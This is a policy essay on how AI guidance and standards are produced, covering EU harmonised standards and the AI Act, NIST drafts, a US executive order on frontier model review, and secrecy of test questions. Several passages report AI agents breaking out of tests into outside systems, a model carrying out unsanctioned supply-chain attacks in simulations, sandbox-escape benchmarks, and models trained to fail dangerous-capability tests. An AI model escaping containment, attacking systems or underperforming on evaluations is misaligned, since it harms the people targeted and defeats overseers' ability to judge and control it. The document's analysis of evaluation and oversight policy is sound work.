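The fourth item in the table, a voluntary code of practice, is for companies that make general-purpose AI models, which other firms build on. These companies can follow the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline makes clear that following the code does not give a firm the presumption of conformity.

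Commitment 8 of the code covers who in a company is responsible for "systemic" risks, the large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Its three measures require the company to divide up four responsibilities, give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

The four responsibilities are risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. If the risk is that a model helps someone attack a power grid, a board committee might oversee how the company handles it. The head of the team building the model might own the risk, which means being responsible for keeping it under control. A chief risk officer might support that team and monitor its work, and internal auditors might check independently whether the controls are good enough. If one person both owned and audited the risk, the company would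 have filled every role but would have no independent check.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out how companies should interpret the Code's commitment on allocating responsibility for risk. It analyses the legal text, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and suggests what to do first. It finds that the division of responsibilities most needs clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for it.

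A developer that has signed the code knows that the commitment applies to it, so the checklist addresses how much is enough, the question Craswell and Calfee studied. It could keep a cautious developer from doing too much, such as setting up four new departments, and a careless one from doing too little, such as only adding four job titles to an organisation chart. By the time it came out, however, the underlying duties had applied for almost 15 months, and the Commission had been able to enforce them for nearly three months. Large developers had presumably already divided up these responsibilities. They can use the checklist to look for gaps, but they will be less willing to rebuild a structure that already works.

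### What a safe harbour adds

Some American states have tried to encourage firms to follow guidance by offering a legal defence to those that do. The Texas safe harbour described earlier protects firms that find their own violations and substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a similar defence to firms that had cured the violation and followed either NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators later postponed the law and kept debating its contents, so a firm should check the current text before relying on that defence.

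The model can be used to estimate roughly what such a defence is worth. Suppose a firm in Texas sees a 10% chance of a $200,000 penalty for one violation that it could not cure, which makes its expected penalty $20,000. The defence would work only if the firm found the problem itself and a court accepted that it had substantially complied. If the firm sees a 50% chance of that, the defence is worth $10,000. The firm would not spend $30,000 on following the profile for the defence alone. But if it feared five such violations, the defence would be worth $50,000, which is more than the profile would cost.

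This suggests two weaknesses in the Texas approach. First, the state bans only certain uses of AI, so a firm that expects never to come near them gains almost nothing from a defence, however careless it is in other ways. Second, the phrase "substantially complies" is vague, which makes the defence less valuable because a firm cannot know in advance whether it has done enough. Some of the uncertainty about the law has become uncertainty about how closely to follow the guidance. A short list of steps that would satisfy the attorney general would make the defence more valuable, though many firms would then take only those steps.

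### Box-ticking, overload and advice that courts can reject

An American trial gives some support to critics' worry that firms given official guidance will complete the paperwork and change nothing else. After its inspectors found violations, OSHA tried to get more employers to respond by using a handout, a clearer covering letter, a reminder postcard and, in the first phase, a telephone call. According to the US Department of Labor's *Using Behavioral Interventions to Help Employers Resolve Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (2017), the share of employers who responded rose by 3.9 percentage points in the first phase and 5.4 in the second. More employers settled and paid their penalties, but the share certifying that they had fixed the hazards did not rise.

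The problem is more serious for some duties than for others. The law required the German websites only to change one setting, which a computer could check from outside, so ticking the box was the same as complying. A "healthy risk culture" at an AI developer is at the other extreme, because a company can hold training sessions and put up posters while everyone still knows that delaying a release is bad for their career. A checklist works better for duties in between, such as deciding who can stop a release, if someone later checks that this person has that power.

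The volume of guidance may be a bigger problem for small firms. In April 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, published *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, a guide based on more than 1,200 government guidelines, industry reports, academic papers and other documents. Spending just half an hour on each document would take one employee about 15 working weeks. The guide sorts the advice by the stage of a project, the part of the organisation and the team that should act on it. The clinic company could use it to look up what its developers should do before launch and ignore the rest.

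This work is useful, but it gives firms another document to read. The Belgian trials suggest that authorities could instead shorten what they already send out and put the required action first. For AI, a regulator might publish a two-page guide for clinics with a few worked examples, and withdraw older documents when new ones replace them. The short guide would have to omit some unusual cases, so firms with unusual products would still need the long version or a lawyer.

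The objection that guidance lacks legal force is harder to answer. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* notes that the national authorities that enforce the Act are expected to follow the guidelines, so they will carry weight in practice well before a case reaches the Court.

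If an official example indicates that the clinic company has the duty, it hardly matters that the example isn't legally binding. Even if the company might put the chance that a court would agree at 90% instead of 100%, its expected fine would be €135,000, still well above the €100,000 cost of compliance. At worst, it would spend that money unnecessarily.

The risk is greater if an example in the guidance suggests that assistants like this one are not high-risk. The company might then put the chance that the duty applies at 10%, which gives an expected fine of €15,000, and would sensibly decide not to comply. But a court could disagree years later, which would mean the company had been breaking the law while following the Commission's advice. The company might have to withdraw or rebuild its product even if the authorities chose not to fine it, and patients would have gone without the protections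 that the court thought they were due.

The EU could reduce this risk by promising not to fine firms for the period when they reasonably relied on its published examples. This would work much like a safe harbour. The Commission would have to write the examples more carefully, because a mistake would protect every firm that copied it. Without such a promise, the company can at least keep a dated record of which example it relied on and why its assistant fits that example. If it relies on the exception for low-risk systems, it has to write down its reasons anyway.

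## Which providers can keep pace with AI

A checklist or standard is most useful before a firm has designed its product. The dates of six recent documents only partly support the claim that governments and standards bodies are too slow to publish in time. People who want industry to lead make this claim, arguing that a model can be obsolete before a committee agrees how to test it.

| Document | Writer | Trigger | First public draft | Final text | Status in early December 2026 |
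|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, on quality management | Standards bodies (CEN and CENELEC) | Commission request, May 2023 | October 2025 | July 2026 | Gives a presumption of conformity since October 2026 |
| AILuminate safety benchmark | Industry consortium (MLCommons) | New working group, October 2023 | April 2024 | December 2024 | In use |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts, convened by the Commission | AI Act in force, August 2024 | November 2024 | July 2025 | In use, voluntary |
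| NIST AI 800-1, on misuse of advanced models | Government | Executive order, October 2023 | July 2024 | None | Apparently still the second draft, from January 2025 |
| Practices for AI agent incidents | Government (three US agencies) | Incidents in July 2026 | None known | 16 October 2026 | Version 1.0, voluntary |
| "Zero draft" on AI documentation | Government, for a standards body | Pilot project, March 2025 | July 2026 | None | Comments closed in September |

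AILuminate, the industry example, took just over 13 months. MLCommons could move quickly partly because nobody has to use AILuminate, so a company that disliked the method had little reason to fight it. The EU code took 11 months, even though about a thousand people took part and the experts finished two months late, which suggests that wide consultation does not have to take years. Companies can agree on promises even faster. Six of them signed the White House Accord less than three months after the July incidents, but they left the standards themselves to later meetings.

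### Why the European standards were late

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. Those listed in the Commission's *General FAQ* include risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The AI Act was still under negotiation, so the experts had to start writing for a law whose wording could change. According to the European Parliament, they missed the first deadline, April 2025. The Commission updated the request that June and gave them until August, which they also missed. The second deadline was never realistic, because CEN and CENELEC had already told Euronews in April that the work would run into 2026.

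CEN and CENELEC told the Council of the EU that the AI standards were late because they were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The newsletter adamleonsmith adds that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established practice to write down. It also points out that standards in other fields run late. The revision of a European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade, and makers of radio equipment had to plan for expensive outside assessments until their cybersecurity standards were ready in 2025.

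The committee could not simply adopt an international text either. The European Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001 used "risk" in a fundamentally different sense from the Act. In ISO management standards, risk is roughly anything that could affect an organisation's objectives, while in the Act it concerns harm to people's health, safety and rights. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the European drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

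In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC acted to speed up the standards, aiming to have them ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups commented on them. If the national members then approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote.

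### EN 18286 and the missing standards

EN 18286, the first standard to complete the process, was not one of the most delayed. The working group agreed unanimously on the draft on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began their meeting, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. The standard also passed a formal vote, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), so it did not use the shortcut. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

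The whole process took about 41 months, little more than half the 6.1-year average for harmonised standards. Most of that time, about 29 months, went on reaching an agreed draft in the working group. The enquiry, vote, publication and Commission review took the other 12, and skipping the formal vote might have saved a few of those.

EN 18286 covers how a provider of high-risk AI organises its work, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard supports Article 17 of the Act. If the clinic assistant turns out to be high-risk, the ten-person company could follow the standard to gain a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not yet for its risk management, data or human oversight.

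In late October 2026 every other standard in the request was still under development. The public enquiries on risk management and cybersecurity closed on 30 July, and the one on logging closed on 20 August. Danish Standards expected the enquiries on bias and on data quality to open only in September. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality website, also lists transparency and human oversight among the unfinished standards. A technical report that was supposed to help firms prepare while they waited has been delayed too. The committee was working on it in November 2025, and it was still on Luxembourg's list of unfinished documents the following autumn.

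EN 18286 took almost nine months to go from the end of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in about April 2027. If the enquiries on bias and data quality opened in September and lasted twelve weeks, it would cite those standards in about September 2027. The shortcut could bring these dates forward, and a failed vote or a critical Commission review could push them back. Either way, CEN and CENELEC will almost certainly miss their end-of-2026 target for some of the six drafts.

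### The Digital Omnibus

The EU responded to the delays by postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

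Standards bodies are only partly to blame. The Omnibus also cites missing common specifications, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Even with perfect standards, a company might have had no national authority to oversee it.

The Commission first proposed a moving start date. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the duties would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission decided that firms had enough support, and no later than the two dates above. The EU's data protection authorities warned that tying the start date to such a decision would undermine legal certainty. The final law uses fixed dates, which are easier to plan around, but the duties will now apply even if some standards are still missing in December 2027.

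The postponement disadvantages the people the Act is meant to protect. A type of system already on the market when the duties start can generally stay there without meeting them until its design changes significantly. If the clinic company released a high-risk assistant to private clinics in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties. This exemption may not last long for AI products, because their makers often replace the underlying model, though the company and the authorities could disagree about whether a new model is a significant change.

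The Omnibus also directly helps small and medium-sized firms by letting all of them set up a simplified quality management system. The Act originally allowed this only for microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff.

### Why the Commission has not written common specifications

The Commission could have written technical rules itself, in the form of common specifications. These give firms the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are harder to depart from, because a provider that does so must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

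Under Article 41, reproduced by activeMind.legal, the Commission can adopt common specifications in several cases, including when it has asked for a standard and the standards bodies have refused or missed the deadline. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. The Commission must also have no reason to expect a suitable standard to be cited within a reasonable period, which is harder to establish while drafts are making progress. Under a recital quoted by Springlex (2024), the Commission should consider whether technical complexity caused the delay before it turns to common specifications, and complexity was part of the cause here.

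The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications at that stage. It valued the standards bodies' technical knowledge and consensus, and could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. Officials had also told EU lawmakers that they were not considering such rules, according to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*.

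This was probably the right decision on grounds of speed. The Commission missed its own deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and writing technical rules on bias or robustness would have been harder. It would also have required many of the experts already working on the standards. But the decision weakened the Commission's bargaining position, because the standards body had less reason to hurry once the Commission had ruled out an alternative.

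### Three months for ten practices

Governments can publish guidance quickly. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a document on AI incidents on 16 October 2026, about three months after AI agents got out of company tests and broke into outside systems in July. It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

The three-month figure makes the work look faster than it was, because the agencies had earlier material to build on. NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, two months before the break-ins, with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the workshop's report on 2 November, after the practices had come out. The agencies also used NIST's cybersecurity framework and incident response guidelines, which had already been through their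 own consultations.

It also helped that the agencies wrote a short list of practices that firms can adapt, without a pass mark or a certificate. They expect new technical solutions to change the details, and they labelled the document version 1.0. Following it gives firms no presumption of conformity, so the agencies did not have to settle every borderline case. CEN and CENELEC could probably have published a similar list in 2023 if the Commission had asked for one, but it would not have given firms the legal certainty they wanted.

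### The draft that stopped

NIST AI 800-1 is the best evidence that governments are not reliably fast. It advises developers of the most capable models on how to keep people from misusing them, for example to build biological weapons. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines on advanced AI, and NIST published the first draft on time in July 2024. It published a second draft in January 2025. President Trump revoked the order a few days later, and after almost two years there is no sign of a final version.

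The change of government is the most likely reason that NIST's guidance on misuse remains unfinished, although NIST's priorities may also have shifted for other reasons. NIST can still finish documents, and it issued final reports on statistics and on monitoring in early 2026. But the US government could leave the misuse guidance unfinished without a vote or a public explanation. Developers can still use the draft, but they cannot tell whether NIST still supports it. CEN and CENELEC delivered their first standard more than a year late, but no single election could have stopped their work.

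An industry body can also lose interest. If the companies that pay for a benchmark stopped finding it useful, they could end their support without explaining why to anyone else.

### What speed costs

Leaders of several AI standards strongly opposed the European shortcut and asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the normal procedure, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that critics thought a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken consensus, while supporters thought the public enquiry would preserve transparency. ETUC reports that the committee's chair then prepared a plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

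The most worrying part of the shortcut is that if a draft passes its enquiry and skips the formal vote, the committee doesn't deal with the comments until the next version. For example, a patients' group might point out that the risk management draft ignores people who do not speak the clinic's language. The working group would normally have to respond before the final vote, but with the shortcut CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with the gap in it. If the Commission then cited the standard, a company that followed it would have a presumption of conformity until a new edition came out.

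Commission officials might catch the gap when they check each standard against the Act. But the Commission holds that it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements, so a weak method could pass. Nobody can yet measure the harm, because none of the six accelerated drafts had become a published standard by late October 2026.

A slow procedure does not guarantee scrutiny either. The European committee's working documents are confidential, and when a campaign group asked for minutes and experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it did not hold them. On 25 November, the European Ombudsman (2026) closed an inquiry into the Commission's role without finding maladministration. Outsiders can comment on a European draft at the enquiry stage, but by then the experts may have spent more than two years settling it in private. A government agency that published its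 first outline would be open to criticism much earlier.

Texts with more legal force need more scrutiny. A mistake in the October practices does little harm, because firms can ignore the advice and the agencies can correct it in version 1.1. But if a harmonised standard contains a mistake, the law can protect every firm that copies it.

Standards bodies are better suited to setting duties and procedures than to writing tests. Rules on who signs off a release or keeps the records might stay useful for ten years, so a 41-month wait for them is tolerable. A set of test questions that separates good models from bad ones for only a year would be useless before it appeared in the Official Journal. Tests should therefore come from a provider that can replace them within months, such as MLCommons or a government institute with a steady budget.

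### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to combine some advantages of both systems. In its "zero drafts" project, it chooses a topic with public input, publishes an outline and then a full draft, revises the draft, and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. The standards body then follows its usual procedure and may change the text. Anyone can comment by email without joining a national committee, and the comments become part of the public record.

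Starting with a good text might considerably shorten the time a committee needs to agree on a draft, which took 29 of the 41 months for EN 18286. NIST also limits its pilot to topics with an established body of research, which avoids one cause of the European delay.

The project has been slow so far. NIST announced it in March 2025 and picked two of the four topics it had first offered. The first full draft, on how developers should document models and datasets for the public, came out 16 months later, in July 2026. The second topic, testing and evaluation, has only an outline. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, who leads the NIST group responsible for the pilot, presents faster standards as something the pilot has yet to demonstrate.

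If NIST submitted the documentation draft at the end of 2026, it would have taken 21 months. A standards body would then have to finish within 20 months to match the 41 months of EN 18286. This is possible but not easy, since ISO projects normally get 18 to 36 months. EN 18286 also covers a different subject, a quality management system with legal effect, which is probably more complex than documentation.

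How soon the standard arrives depends largely on whether the committee treats NIST's text as nearly finished. EN 18286 went from agreed draft to publication in nine months because the experts had already debated and accepted it. The people who emailed NIST have not agreed to its text, and committee members from other countries may want to reopen questions that an American agency considers settled. In the meantime, a small company can use the public draft for free to document its model, though it may have to redo some of that work when the standard is published.

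## What governments should withhold

NIST loses nothing by publishing a draft on how to document a model, but publishing a test can ruin it, because the questions may get into training data or developers may tune their models to the test. Some questions would also teach readers something dangerous. Governments therefore have good reasons to keep some test material secret. The US government has gone further and withheld the rules of its review programme for advanced models.

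### How a leaked test misleads

When a model has trained on a benchmark's questions and answers, researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model would get 60% of new questions right but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the benchmark. It gets all of that quarter right and 60% of the rest:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 60% = 70%

If a model's true accuracy is *a* and it has memorised a share *m* of the test answers, contamination adds *m*(1 − *a*) to its score, so weaker models gain more from the same *m*. With a quarter of the answers memorised, a model with a true accuracy of 40% scores 55%, while one with 90% scores 92.5%. Contamination can also put models in the wrong order. The contaminated 40% model would outscore an uncontaminated model with a true accuracy of 50%.

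An evaluator who has held back some questions can estimate what share of the published ones a model has memorised. If the model scores 70% on the published questions and 60% on unpublished ones of the same difficulty, it has memorised about (0.70 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or 25%, of the published set. With 200 questions of each kind, the margin of error on the 10-point gap is about 9 points, so the memorised share could be anywhere from about 2% to nearly half.

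In a test of dangerous abilities, memorised answers would make a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer that wanted to avoid a government review would prefer its model to look less dangerous, and could train it to refuse or fail the questions the developer knew about. A model that can do 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but has learned to fail on a quarter of the set, would score 45%. Developers can also tune a model to a test in good faith, by keeping whatever changes raise its score.

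Dangerous content is a problem for far fewer tests. Nobody could do harm with the clinic company's 200 patient messages. But a test of whether a model can help someone make a virus more dangerous needs an expert's answer key, which would be just as useful to someone trying to make such a virus. NIST can consult openly on how to run uplift studies without publishing such a key. Biological instructions stay dangerous, while a hacking test built on an unknown flaw in real software is dangerous to publish only until the maker fixes the flaw and users install the fix.

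### What secrecy costs

Published rules let a developer predict whether the government will want to review its next model. The developer can then plan for the delay, warn its customers and set aside staff to answer questions.

Publication also helps outsiders find mistakes. Suppose a government reviews every model that scores at least 80% on a hacking test, but 5% of the answers in the test's key are wrong. A model that can solve 82% of the tasks would score about 0.95 × 82%, or 78%, so the government would not review it. Outsiders who could read the key might find the errors quickly.

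Finally, other people can repeat a published test. A different computing budget or number of attempts can change a score greatly, so a result from a secret test is hard to interpret even if the tester is honest. Steven Tiell of the Atlantic Council warns in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues) that Congress, the states and operators of critical infrastructure will have to act on assessments they cannot verify.

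A government can often avoid most of the danger of publication, and keep most of the benefit, by withholding test questions, answers and details of unfixed weaknesses while publishing rules, methods and overall results.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models".

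The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. It lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to strengthen their defences. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. The order rules out using its section on the framework to create a compulsory licence.

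The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. However, it does not require the government to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). On 4 August, officials went over the finished framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and told them that the White House would not publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials still planned a public event to promote it. A few details leaked, including that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

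The framework's secrecy matters more because companies cannot safely ignore it. In June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for 19 days. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Companies left out of the August briefing may also decide against a review just because they know too little about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

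Some observers are less worried about the secrecy. Kit Conklin, another Atlantic Council expert, considers classified benchmarks with strong confidentiality far better than broad licensing. A Semafor column argues that the government has little to hide yet because the science of assessing these models is so young. If so, the secrecy is less sinister, but the security argument for it is also weaker, since a document without a settled method would give an attacker little help.

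### The administration's reason

At first the White House gave no reason for withholding its AI model evaluation framework. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether officials were worried about national security or did not want outside advice.

The reason emerged through a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers may use them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

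On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the office claimed that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information and exemptions for commercial secrets, presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.

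Of the 30 records, 28 were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early. The office withheld them partly because the names came from confidential customer lists, which is a good reason to keep the names secret. Thieves could also use a list of partners to work out where to look for an unreleased model that is good at hacking. The government could still publish the criteria for choosing partners.

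The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. It might contain a threshold or a description of a test, but officials could black out those lines. The office replied that it could not reasonably separate and release any part of the records. That is hard to accept for a document whose main purpose, according to the order, is to set out how companies and the government should work together. A speaker in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) said officials might have good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works."

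Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, argues that final agency decisions are public records. If the July document is the final version, his argument weakens the claim about internal deliberation, which generally protects advice given before a decision, but it does not defeat the national security claim. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by early November.

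### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a government may reasonably review advanced models before release and keep some technical details secret. De Mooy proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer these questions:

1. **What makes a model covered?** Officials should state the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the evidence they need and how the NSA's director decides. A developer should be able to predict the answer before it finishes training.
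2. **How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?** The order does not define when the 30 days start or what would justify an extension. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power.
3. **Who gets early access, and by what criteria?** About 100 organisations had it in August, but the government had published no criteria.
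4. **What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?** It should get written reasons, with only narrow security redactions, and a right of appeal to another authority.
5. **What will the public learn, and when?** De Mooy wants at least yearly figures on the number of reviews, their length and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction.

The government could set time limits, access criteria and an appeal procedure without revealing anything about its tests. It could also safely publish yearly figures. Written reasons need more care, because a developer that collected them for several models might work out what the tests contain.

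The criteria for which models are covered are the hardest for a government to publish. A vague description such as "advanced hacking ability" gives developers little help, but a precise one would show them how to keep a model just below the threshold. Developers still need to know roughly what the government is worried about to have any chance of predicting whether a model will be reviewed.

### Did the US testing centre stop publishing?

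A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told NIST's AI testing centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid fears that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would continue testing models internally.

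Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publish as much as possible. In his letter, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

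The centre has continued to publish some of its work. NIST has since listed its work on three Chinese models: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which it assessed jointly with AISI. GLM-5.2 came out a week after the Journal's report, so the centre must have finished assessing it after the report. The centre has also published guidance, including the October practices on AI incidents.

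The newer assessments rule out a complete and lasting ban, but not a narrower one. None of them covers an American model, so the pause may have applied only to models that go through the new review, or officials may have lifted it for foreign ones. But the gap in American results began before the order. The latest assessment of an American model on NIST's list is a joint test with AISI from late 2024, so the lack of American results since June does not show that the instruction had any effect.

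### What AISI publishes

AISI has published cyber test results for leading American models. One is Mythos Preview, an early version of the model that reportedly worried officials in Washington. Another is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI describes as the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A hospital's security team could use such findings to decide how urgently to improve its defences, while an attacker would learn that a model is capable but not how to carry out the attack.

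AISI also publishes many methods and some complete tests, such as SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. In February 2026 it introduced an automated technique for getting past the best-defended models' safeguards. Developers can use such a technique to find weaknesses in their own defences, but it could also help attackers. Whether AISI should publish it depends on how much detail it gives and whether developers can prepare first.

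AISI keeps other tests private. On its blog, it promises to share "many" of its tools and findings, but the list of posts does not show what it has held back. When AISI has published no result for a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it tested that model. Yearly figures of the kind De Mooy wants from the US government would help here too.

### Designs between full secrecy and full publication

Governments can combine several ways of keeping part of a test secret. Each deals with some of the reasons for secrecy better than others.

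| Design | Leaks into training data | Tuning to the test | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public method, private questions | Prevents them while the questions stay private | Reduces it | Protects it |
| Rotating questions | Limits them | Reduces it | Does not protect it if old questions come out |
| Public threshold, classified test | Prevents them while the test stays secret | Reduces it, but developers can aim below the threshold | Protects it |
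| Tiered disclosure | Prevents them if insiders keep the questions private | Reduces it for developers without access | Protects it if insiders are trustworthy |

Governments should publish a test's method but withhold its questions. MLCommons already holds back some prompts in its AILuminate benchmark, and Hassabis's proposed standards body would eventually keep its questions from the labs. When the method is public, outsiders can criticise it and write similar questions, though they cannot check the answer key. A few outside experts could check it under a confidentiality agreement.

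Keeping the test questions private is hard. If the developer hosts the model, every question passes through the developer's computers, so the evaluator needs a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions or training on them. The model may also pick up clues about the test. When AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

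A public method may also reveal more as AI improves. In October 2026, AISI published research on whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, withholding a dangerous tool gives little protection when a detailed description of it is public. Testers may then also need to withhold parts of the method.

**Rotating questions.** An evaluator can regularly replace its questions and publish the old ones, so that outsiders can find mistakes in them, though only after they have been used. Suppose 5% of a private set leaks into training data every three months. After a year, a model with a true accuracy of 60% that had memorised the leaked answers would score 68%. If the evaluator replaced the whole set every three months, leaks would add no more than two points to the model's score.

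Replacing questions makes it harder to compare models over time. The evaluator can correct for this by giving both sets to a reference model. If that model scores 70% on the old set and 64% on the new one, the new set is probably about six points harder, and another model's 66% on it corresponds to roughly 72% on the old set. The reference model must not have memorised the old questions, so it should be one trained before those questions were published. Questions about weapons should stay private even after the evaluator stops using them.

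According to De Mooy, the US government has for decades published export control limits, such as those on encryption key length or chip performance, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies can work out their duties without seeing the tests, but they cannot check or repeat the tests.

Unlike the length of an encryption key, a model's hacking ability cannot be known before the model is trained. A public threshold for AI therefore has to use something a company can measure in advance, such as the amount of computing used in training. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, while the EU's AI Act uses a tenth of that, 10²⁵.

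The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to its danger, because better algorithms need less computing and a small amount of extra training can add new abilities. De Mooy would use a computing threshold only as a first screen, alongside tests of dangerous capabilities and checks for major changes after training. The threshold could then be fairly low, because a harmless model above it would normally be cleared for release after testing.

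Governments can also use tiered disclosure, which gives different groups different amounts of information. For a test of a model's hacking ability, the public might get the rules, the method and the overall result. The developer could also see the records of its own model's attempts, with the most sensitive parts removed. Vetted researchers and allied governments could check the questions and repeat the test. Only the testers and the maker of the affected software would see details of an unfixed flaw, and the testers could share them more widely once users had installed the fix.

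Tiered access is the most flexible design, because it lets governments treat harmless rules and dangerous answers differently. The order already allows some tiering, since officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The joint test of Kimi K3 shows that the American and British institutes can work together on sensitive cyber evaluations. But somebody has to decide who belongs in each tier, and every extra reader could leak the questions. Governments should therefore publish the criteria for access, even if they withhold the names of those who have it.

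The White House framework has something like access tiers, but it puts the rules themselves in a restricted tier. A start-up that missed the August briefing cannot read them, even though they might also apply to its next model.

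## Whether government or industry control distorts the content

Officials can keep a framework secret, and they can also change what a public one covers. Critics of government provision fear that guidance will change after elections, with each new administration deleting topics it dislikes and telling its testers to focus on rival countries. Critics of industry control fear that companies will write standards to suit their own products. For example, a large developer might prefer a rule that requires a ten-person company to test its entire clinic assistant but places no requirements on the firm that supplies the underlying model.

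Government or industry could distort a document without falsifying any results, by choosing which risks it covers and who has to deal with them. Outsiders will find it harder to notice an omitted topic than to check a calculation.

### The American institute's two new names

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported in late May that an early draft of the announcement kept "safety" in the name and gave the centre largely the same responsibilities as before.

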